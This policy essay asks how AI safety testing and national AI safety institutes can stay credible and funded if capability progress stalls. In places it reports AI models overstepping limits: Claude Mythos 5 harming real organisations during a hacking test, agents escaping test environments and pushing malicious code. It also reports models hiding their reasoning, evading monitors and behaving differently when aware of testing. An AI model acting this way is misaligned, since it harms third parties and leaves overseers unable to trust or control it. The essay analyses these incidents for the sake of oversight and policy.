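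## How does testing stay credible when nothing alarming turns up?

The rule for biological weapons sketched above depends on a quick test that still works and on officials who believe its results. Both are fairly easy to maintain while progress is fast. Developers release new models every few weeks, and testers try to find any new abilities before criminals do. Testing is then mainly an early warning, and even a crude test is useful because a worrying result leads to a closer look.

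During a lull, testers have to show that the risk is still low and notice when it rises. Crude tests are much less useful for this because hardly anyone investigates a reassuring result. The important measure of a test is how often it misses a real danger.

Testers can easily miss alarming behaviour if they run a test only a few times. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If AISI had run the exercise only five times, it would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

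### Why a clean record costs money

Safety testers who never issue a warning during a lull in AI progress can lose their budget, even if they are right every time. Tornado forecasters, by contrast, lose some trust when they warn too often.

Suppose a legislator is evenly split between believing that no model will ever become dangerous and believing that there is a 5% chance each year that one will. Even if the second view is correct, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of five years without an alarm. Five clean years should therefore raise her confidence in the first view only from 50% to 56%. Most people would find them much more convincing than that. A clean record also doesn't show that the tests work, because a broken test finds nothing either.

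Some of the legislator's doubts about the cost may be fair. If this year's models barely differ from last year's, repeating every expensive trial is a waste. The model rule for biological weapons would avoid most of that waste, because it calls for a full trial only if a model does well on the quick test.

Xavier (2026) recommends in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that public bodies monitor AI's capabilities permanently and review their rules every three or six months, whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. With a fixed schedule, testers would not have to justify each round separately, though Xavier has not tried the scheme.

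### How long must a flat spell last?

Before anyone cuts back testing because progress seems to have stalled, someone has to establish that it has. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so six months without a new record would leave it 7 points below trend. A single release can close most of that gap. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in November 2026, which is more than four months of progress at the usual rate.

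Records come unevenly even when the trend is steady. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. The next record, from Google DeepMind three and a half months later, was only 2 points higher, about half of what the trend implied. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's o3 added 2.4 points and brought the record almost exactly back to trend.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for these models are about 3 to 5 points wide, or roughly 2 points either way, which makes the gap between two scores uncertain by about 3 points either way. A shortfall therefore becomes meaningful at around 8 points, more than one large release and measurement error could together explain.

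How soon a flat spell produces an 8-point shortfall depends on where the trend line starts. A line starting in September 2024 would have reached only about 167 by November 2026, so the record of 174 was already half a year ahead of it.

| Months without a new record after November 2026 | Compared with a 14-point trend starting at 174 | Compared with the line from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 below | 3.5 above |
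| 6 | 7 below | Level |
| 9 | 10.5 below | 3.5 below |
| 12 | 14 below | 7 below |
| 18 | 21 below | 14 below |

The shortfall passes 8 points after seven months when measured from the latest record, and after thirteen months when measured from the longer line. Six flat months are therefore a reason to look more closely, but progress has to stay flat for about a year before that is good evidence of a stall.

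A slowdown is harder to detect than a complete stop. If the pace fell to 6 points a year, the rate for models without step-by-step reasoning, the record would take a year to fall 8 points behind a trend starting at 174 and nearly two years to fall that far below the longer line.

A long flat spell can end abruptly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 spent longer at the top of the index than any other model. The pace then nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its oldest scores are very uncertain. Anyone who declared a stall late in GPT-4's run would have done so shortly before progress sped up.

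Officials also need to choose their baseline in advance, because the normal pace of progress changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace later halved, people might call it a stall even though progress would be about as fast as in that earlier period.

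They should also compare scores from a single edition of the index. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds models and tests, and past scores can move by a few points, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. They need other measures besides the index, too. Epoch AI used four when it examined whether progress had accelerated, including METR's task-length estimates and a combined score for mathematics.

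### Ceilings and hidden models

You learn little from a test once models get nearly everything right, because a much better model can score only slightly higher. Epoch AI built its index partly because individual tests kept reaching this point. If nobody added harder tests, the index would eventually flatten too, and progress would seem to have stalled.

When a test for dangerous abilities is too easy for a model, testers cannot tell how far the model's abilities extend beyond what the test measures. METR found that most of the tests of autonomous work used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had reached this limit. The company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The staff may have been right, but outsiders cannot rerun a survey as they can a test, and employees have an interest in the answer.

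Companies can also keep their strongest models to themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July, when the company's most capable model was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5 and was used only internally. The Epoch index relies on published results and Epoch AI's own tests, so it normally omits such models. Anthropic's pause on general releases, which began on 30 November, could therefore keep publicly measured capabilities lower while its research continued. In a market correction, a company short of chips might also use its best model for its own research instead of paying to serve it to millions of customers.

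METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial answer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Participation was voluntary, so a company could drop out of the next round just when its internal models pulled ahead of its public ones. To detect a stall in progress reliably, a regulator would need test scores for both.

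### When the model is too weak to do harm

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It considered eight ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Much of the case depends on the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would pick up signs of a model secretly planning such things. If that claim holds, finding no signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

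Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report.

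A model's limited ability is a good safety argument during a stall but a poor one in a rebound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 0.1% chance that it could succeed, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would miss it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. In a stall, the 0.1% figure hardly changes, so the argument could remain sound for years.

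If a much more capable model then raised the middle figure to 50%, the risk would grow 500-fold to 1 in 40, even if no one had weakened a safeguard. The company might have had little reason to improve the other two figures during the quiet years, and its long record without accidents would come from models that could not have caused one. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

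Regulators could still accept such an argument if they limited it to models of similar ability, for example those that score up to 3 points above the tested model on the same edition of an index. For models above that limit, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work. The limit would be rough, because a general index may not track skill at sabotage, but it would stop developers from reusing an old safety argument for the first model released when progress picks up again.

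### Risk without rising scores

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One of the most useful kinds of evidence is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model that plans to cheat may write down its plan there, and a second AI model that reads the text can flag it.

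*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In AISI's tests, recent models solved more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and were better at controlling what their reasoning showed when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions, and did so more often than older models. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

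These changes came while general ability was also rising, so they don't prove that monitoring would get worse during a stall, but it could. Reasoning text takes computing power to produce, so a developer that wanted to cut costs could train a model to reach the same answers with less of it. The model's test scores would stay the same, but its monitors would have less to read.

Misuse can also grow when the best models stop improving. AISI measured how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If closed models stopped improving, open ones might catch up within a year, and criminals can remove an open model's safeguards.

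### What earns trust in a lull

Testers can make a clean result more convincing by publishing what they expect before they test. In May 2026 AISI published a forecast of how people were likely to lose the ability to oversee AI. By December it had measured many of the properties involved, and Taylor and colleagues reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. Because the forecast was public, readers can see where AISI was too optimistic.

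Medicine has better evidence that committing in advance changes results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure of success beforehand, only 2 did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, but many of the earlier successes probably came from choosing the measure after seeing the results. No comparable evidence exists on whether published predictions help a testing body keep its budget.

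A null result should come with an account of how thoroughly the testers searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives one. The company first searched about 141,000 records of test sessions for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. It discovered a fourth while gathering records to share with METR, so a summary of only the first search would have been wrong. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as severe. Readers can judge the final result because they know about the earlier miss. During a stall, publishing null results in this detail would also give testers a baseline for the next generation of models. The American testing centre cannot offer that baseline while it publishes nothing.

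Replication by outsiders is the best protection against testers who find what their employer hopes for. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not found. A second exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, also found weaknesses that the company had not found itself.

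Outsiders cannot always tell what a clean result means. After the hacking exercise that went wrong, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of how Claude behaved. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being tested. METR (2026) had warned in March that this awareness might make Anthropic's reassuring results weaker evidence. The question would matter even more during a lull in capability progress, when almost all results would be reassuring.

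Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A quiet period would give researchers time to agree on such methods if their funding continued. METR, at least, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, while interest was high.

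Tests of present harms give a testing body something useful to report even when the rarer dangers have not appeared. AI-aided hacking is the obvious harm to test for. The July *Epoch Brief* described a spike in reports of software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI was finding them on a large scale. A body that could tell hospitals and banks which attacks the newest free models make possible would have users who wanted it to continue. Nobody has shown that this protects the budget for testing rarer dangers, and the more popular work might displace that testing.

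Testing for present harms has its own risks, as AISI's exercise showed. The institute disclosed the incident, paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls on internet access. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most testing by the end of September. It is too early to know whether this openness more than made up for the trust lost through the accident.

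Finally, testers need fresh questions, because old ones leak into the data companies use to train their models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that 64 tasks, about 34% of the collection from which METR drew its main benchmark, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of them are among the 97 tasks METR used. A model may score well on such tasks because it has seen the answers. During a stall, leaked answers could make scores rise slowly and hide the lack of progress.

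New questions make results harder to compare from year to year. The usual solution is to give the old and new tests to the same models for a while. The Epoch index similarly estimates each test's difficulty from the results of models that have taken several tests, so Epoch AI can add a harder test without starting a new scale. Epoch AI's new EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience, still left models plenty of room to improve in July 2026. A testing body would need to fund this overlap every year, even when the old tests seem good enough, because a rebound in capability progress would leave no time to calibrate new ones.

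## Which AI safety institutes would last?

Keeping tests up to date and records unbroken requires an employer that funds the work every year, even when it finds nothing. In public AI testing, that employer is usually a small institute that ministers set up in a hurry inside an existing department. The oldest is three years old, and none has been through a long quiet period, so the best evidence on whether they will last comes from other public bodies.

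### How often public bodies die

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations in the US federal government in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. That is a death rate of about a third of one percent a year. Kaufman thought that laws, congressional committees, loyal staff and the groups an organisation served all helped to protect it, as did legislators' habit of basing each budget on the previous year's.

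Kaufman's comparison of two dates misses every organisation that opened after the first and closed before the second. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) includes them. It traced the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by the end of that period. At Kaufman's rate, losing that many would take almost three hundred years. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since one researcher may count a reorganisation as a termination when another does not. But the short-lived organisations that Kaufman's method left out probably explain most of it.

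Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when opponents of the politicians who had created them took power. In a later book he reported that agencies lasted longer if their founders had insulated them from the president, for example by putting them under a commission whose members served fixed terms. Oliver James and colleagues similarly found in *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016) that British executive agencies were more at risk under a new government or minister.

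In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and Marco Steenbergen studied the survival of bodies that the US government created during the 1930s New Deal. A body's original design affected its chances of survival, but the effect of a given feature changed as the body aged. A drafter can therefore improve an institute's odds in its first years, but can promise little about its third decade.

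On this evidence, AI safety institutes are poorly placed to last, because they are young, few have their own statute, and ministers can replace most of their heads. Counting closures also misses mandate drift, in which a body stays open but its purpose, independence or output changes.

### The end of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has already closed one expert body that advised it on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created OTA in 1972, and over 23 years it wrote about 750 studies on subjects such as nuclear waste, genetic testing and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. By 1995 OTA cost about $22 million a year, more than twice what the American AI testing centre gets now, before adjusting for inflation.

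In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in forty years after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took too long over its studies and duplicated the work of other congressional agencies, and some conservatives still resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile shield. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final spending law paid only for closing the office. OTA shut on 29 September 1995, seven weeks after Netscape's share offering set off the dot-com boom. Public interest in technology was growing fast, so a loss of interest does not explain the closure.

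Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) offers a better explanation. OTA protected itself by staying neutral between parties and committees, which made it few enemies but also left few people with a strong reason to defend it. Ordinary members could not request studies. The committee leaders who could were mostly House Democrats, and they lost their posts when the majority changed.

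Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the agency still legally exists and an appropriation could revive it, but several attempts to pass one have failed. The Government Accountability Office began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, 24 years after OTA closed. OTA had the protections people usually recommend for AI institutes, a statute and a bipartisan board, but Congress had to renew its funding every year.

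### An American centre with three names

The US Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops ways of measuring things. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the institute lost the policy behind it but stayed open because NIST has its own law and budget.

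In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the centre to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. In May 2026 the department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before and after release. Up to that point, the renaming seemed to have done the centre little harm.

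The centre already had trouble keeping a director. In April the department had hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, and pushed him out four days later over his ties to the company, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and an official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, who had started only at the end of June, also became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

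In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to frontier models for testing up to 30 days before wider release. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre went on testing for the government, but the public could no longer see the results. In August members of Congress began asking why the results were being withheld.

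A third name followed that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

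Critics of this arrangement fear that political appointees will alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the same reporter that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends. Each of these changes was small and none needed a vote in Congress, but together they turned a unit that published its reviews into one that advises the White House in private. It would still qualify as a survivor in a count like Kaufman's.

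### What Congress and the president have offered

The centre would be harder to abolish if it had its own law. The House bill would provide one and authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, considered too little. Roll Call reports that he proposed raising the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want a fight over it to endanger the bill.

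An authorisation does not guarantee funding. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and five weeks into fiscal 2027 the Associated Press still gave the allocation as $10 million. The bill would stop a president from ending the centre by order, but a future Congress could still underfund it. Even with more money, its mandate could drift unless the centre had a duty to publish its results and a director whom the White House could not dismiss for doing so.

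Trump has meanwhile created a body with even less protection, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and days later he named four officials to lead the force: the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's research chief, the government's personnel director and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority or budget and answers to the president and his chief of staff.

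Ferguson has also opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation could make outside testers like METR more cautious about what they publish. The force may matter a great deal while the president cares about AI, but if he lost interest it could disappear without an announcement, since it has no staff to dismiss and no budget to cut.

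Congress has three proposals for something sturdier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
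- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release would do the most to give a regulator lasting users, because a company that cannot sell a model without approval wants the regulator to have enough staff. American drug makers have paid fees to speed up the review of their products since 1992, and they lobby for the system's renewal. The power to block releases would also create determined opponents, especially among companies short of cash. Having only one Republican backer offers little protection against later repeal. Any of the three regulators would need to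 settle its relationship with the existing centre, whose few experts it would probably want to hire.

### Britain's institute

The British institute has already survived the kind of political turnover that Lewis and James found dangerous. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government opened it in November 2023, Labour won power in July 2024, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Labour renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, where safety had become less of a priority. Labour also told the institute to stop working on bias and free speech, and to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

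Britain's AISI is in as weak a legal position as the American centre. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Labour ministers talked in 2024 of making it an independent body by law, but have not done so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026, according to a Politico report they cite, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It can therefore lose its main source of information through a decision in another country, even when companies are willing to share their models.

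AISI's strengths are its money and people. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has more than a hundred technical experts, and DSIT, its parent department, says they have tested more than 30 advanced models. In October the government promised another £120 million, roughly two years of AISI's present budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this alongside £165 million for defence against biological threats, £60 million for AI-powered cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in vital computer systems. AISI is now part of a national security package, so cutting it alone would look odd.

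The same package gives part of the work to a possible competitor, a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million plus up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. During a lull in AI progress, a minister looking for savings might ask why Britain needs both bodies. The lab would also suffer if either company went bankrupt, because its credits with that company would become worthless.

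AISI's most prominent act so far was its directors' letter to the prime minister on 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell judged that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, while stressing that they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), they also reported that the measured length of hacking tasks AI could finish alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time was under five months. Annual growth therefore rose from nearly threefold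 to more than fivefold.

The letter persuaded Burnham to act. He asked AISI to publish it, set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and made AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham is offering its expertise to other governments. He told Parliament that it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July. An adviser this close to the prime minister gets attention that OTA never had, but it also becomes identified with him and with one forecast. If capabilities stalled in 2027, opponents would quote the letter against AISI, and its directors' best defence would be what the letter said about uncertainty.

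Narayan compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created with four inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The precedent is encouraging because the inspectorate worked under its own name until 1975, when it joined the new Health and Safety Executive. But the inspectors had legal power to enter any mill, whereas AISI's testers need an invitation from AI companies.

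### The European office and the international network

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. The European Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, but the office's work rests on a statute. The AI Act makes the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose models and entrusts the job to the office. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, test a model without the developer's consent, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could rename or merge the office, but it would still have these duties until the European Parliament and the national governments changed the law.

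The office is part of a Commission department, so it is not independent of politicians. The department's other tasks include helping European companies build and adopt AI. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, some of whom work on innovation rather than safety. Its funding is steadier than an American agency's because the EU sets broad budget limits for seven years at a time. The current period ends in 2027, and governments are negotiating the next one now, while interest in AI safety is high.

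The institutes also belong to an international network, which grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. Its ten founding members, including the EU, first met in San Francisco that November. They have since run joint tests to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. The network has no treaty and no budget of its own. In December 2025 its members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

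The network's members differ more than their shared label implies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides a legal basis for its institute. France coordinates several existing public laboratories and did not create a new legal body. Such a network rarely disbands, since its members can easily keep meeting, but it can do no more than they do.

| Body | Legal basis | Money | Independence | Who relies on its work | Aims besides catastrophic risk |
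|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | None of its own; a unit of NIST | $10 million a year | Low: acting director, informal reporting to the White House | Security officials; developers that want a federal tester | Standards, innovation, assessing Chinese models |
| UK institute | None of its own; part of a ministry | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | Low on paper, greater in practice | Ministers, cyber-security officials, testers who use its software | Crime, cyber defence, technical standards |
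| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties and powers in the AI Act | Commission budget within seven-year limits | Part of the Commission, but no single government controls it | Companies that must comply; national regulators | Promoting AI, enforcing other parts of the Act |
| International network | A joint statement | Whatever members contribute | That of its members | The member institutes | Common ways of measuring AI |

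### A crash and a stall

In scenario B, with money falling, governments would need testers as much as before, but the American and British bodies would depend on struggling companies to cooperate voluntarily. Helping outside testers takes engineers' time, and waiting 30 days for them puts a company behind when rivals release new models every few weeks. A struggling developer could stop giving them access. The EU AI Office would keep its access because it can fine a company that refuses. The risk is that it wouldn't use this power. European leaders have already delayed the rules on high-risk uses, and they would be reluctant to see a large fine on a company that employs people in their countries and is running out of cash.

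A crash would at least help public bodies hire. They pay less than AI companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count attracting good people anyway among AISI's achievements. When companies cut jobs, the same salary attracts more experienced staff, and computing power for tests also gets cheaper. Britain could take advantage of this if the £120 million survived the fall in tax receipts that tends to follow a market slump. The American centre could not on $10 million, and the hiring cap in the House bill would limit it even if Congress gave it more money.

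Scenario C, a lasting stall in capability, would show whether anyone wants these institutes for anything besides forecasts. The American centre would probably keep its name and a few staff inside NIST. Its present users are mostly in the White House, and they would lose interest when the president did or leave with him in January 2029. OTA's closure suggests that a small budget offers little protection, because cutting a small agency is an easy way to look thrifty.

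AISI's prospects in a stall depend on its ties to cyber security, because hospitals and ministries would still need help against attacks. Britain faced more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, by Burnham's account, and AI apparently helped whoever forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Britain must hold an election by August 2029, which could bring in a government with no loyalty to AISI two years into a stall. The most likely outcome then would be a merger with the cyber-security centre, and staff who study whether models might escape human control would have the hardest time justifying their jobs.

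Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI widen its base of users by supporting British firms that test AI commercially, a sector that employs about 12,500 people, and by helping to set the requirements that such firms must meet to win government contracts. Other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, but they have no vote on the British budget. Firms that had built their business around AISI's methods would be the kind of supporters that OTA lacked, though they would also have views about how strict the tests should be. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading AISI's technical staff across too much work.

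The EU AI Office is the most likely of the four to still exist and keep its powers after five years of little capability progress. Companies would still have to comply with the Act, and officials would still have to answer their questions. The office might shift staff and attention towards helping European industry, which it could do without breaking any rule. The network would survive in either scenario, but how active it was would depend almost entirely on Britain and the EU.

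### Did the turn to security save them?

Britain shifted its institute's focus towards security in February 2025. The United States made a similar change that June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the US centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. In both countries, people who had wanted the institutes to study discrimination lost out. It is less clear whether the changes also set back work on catastrophic risks.

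The case that emphasising security saved the institutes rests mainly on Britain. Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute when political interest in safety was near its lowest, and it then kept its staff, gained partners in the police and cyber-security services and received more money. Its work still extends beyond hacking and weapons. It studies whether people can monitor advanced models, and its directors' letter was about losing control of them, the most speculative danger on the list.

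The American record supports the opposite view. The June order, whose stated purpose was to protect critical infrastructure, strengthened cyber-security officials at the centre's expense, and one of those officials told the centre to stop publishing. Security agencies tend to be secretive, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed report on how a model attacks a power grid could help an attacker. But a tester that publishes nothing has no readers to defend its budget and, unlike OTA with its 750 studies, no public work to cite.

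Two cases cannot settle this, and the countries differ in too many other ways. Britain's testers disclosed their own accident and published unwelcome findings under the security label, which suggests that the label does not force an institute into silence. The difference seems to depend on who is in charge. Burnham chose to publish the letter of 29 November, but no law gives AISI the right to publish against a minister's wishes, so a different prime minister could have withheld it. The British institute is therefore hardly better protected than the American one, although it is in better condition.

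## Which mix of rules works whether or not progress slows?

The British institute has experts and money but almost no legal powers, while the EU AI Office has strong powers that it may be reluctant to use. AI policy specialists disagree about whether a government should start with experts and money or with legal powers, how strict its rules should be, and whether AI needs special rules at all. Most take one of four positions, each of which would leave a country in a different condition after a stall in progress.

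### Four positions

Winter and Bullock want governments to build their ability to regulate now and put off most binding rules until they know more. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can say what dangers that would bring, and a government needs years to hire experts and learn to handle secret information. Officials who waited for proof would start too late and probably regulate clumsily. So Winter and Bullock recommend confidential reporting by developers, government testing, better security against theft and much more hiring, including a reserve of private experts for emergencies. These measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow companies down. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every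 few months.

Advocates of almost unlimited spending argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money many times over. They accept that a clear plateau would make most of the programme redundant, but during a stall people would be arguing about whether progress had plateaued.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore recommend that policymakers fund research that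 reduces uncertainty, such as studies of how criminals use AI. They also favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and more technical staff in government. A stall in AI progress would change little in this programme, because it doesn't depend on fast progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building AI and bans on open models. They consider such limits almost impossible to enforce, and they think relying on a few licensed companies would leave society badly exposed if one failed. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047 did so because they found its justification unconvincing.

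Others want binding limits now, while the public is alarmed. In Congress, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is more cautious. He argues that if a company's product might kill everyone, the law should stop the company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He says governments should at least be "building the brakes" so that they can slow development if evidence of danger grows.

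Carlsmith argues that rival countries can sometimes hold back from rushing to build superintelligence. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may do better by holding back as well. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

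A stall would give safety researchers some of the time that limits are supposed to provide. It would also remove many voters' reason for accepting limits, so supporters of limits have the most to lose from waiting.

The fourth position is that AI needs little regulation of its own. Winter and Bullock cite the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants governments to enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. On this view, if progress stalled, waiting would have been right, and there would be no special rules to repeal.

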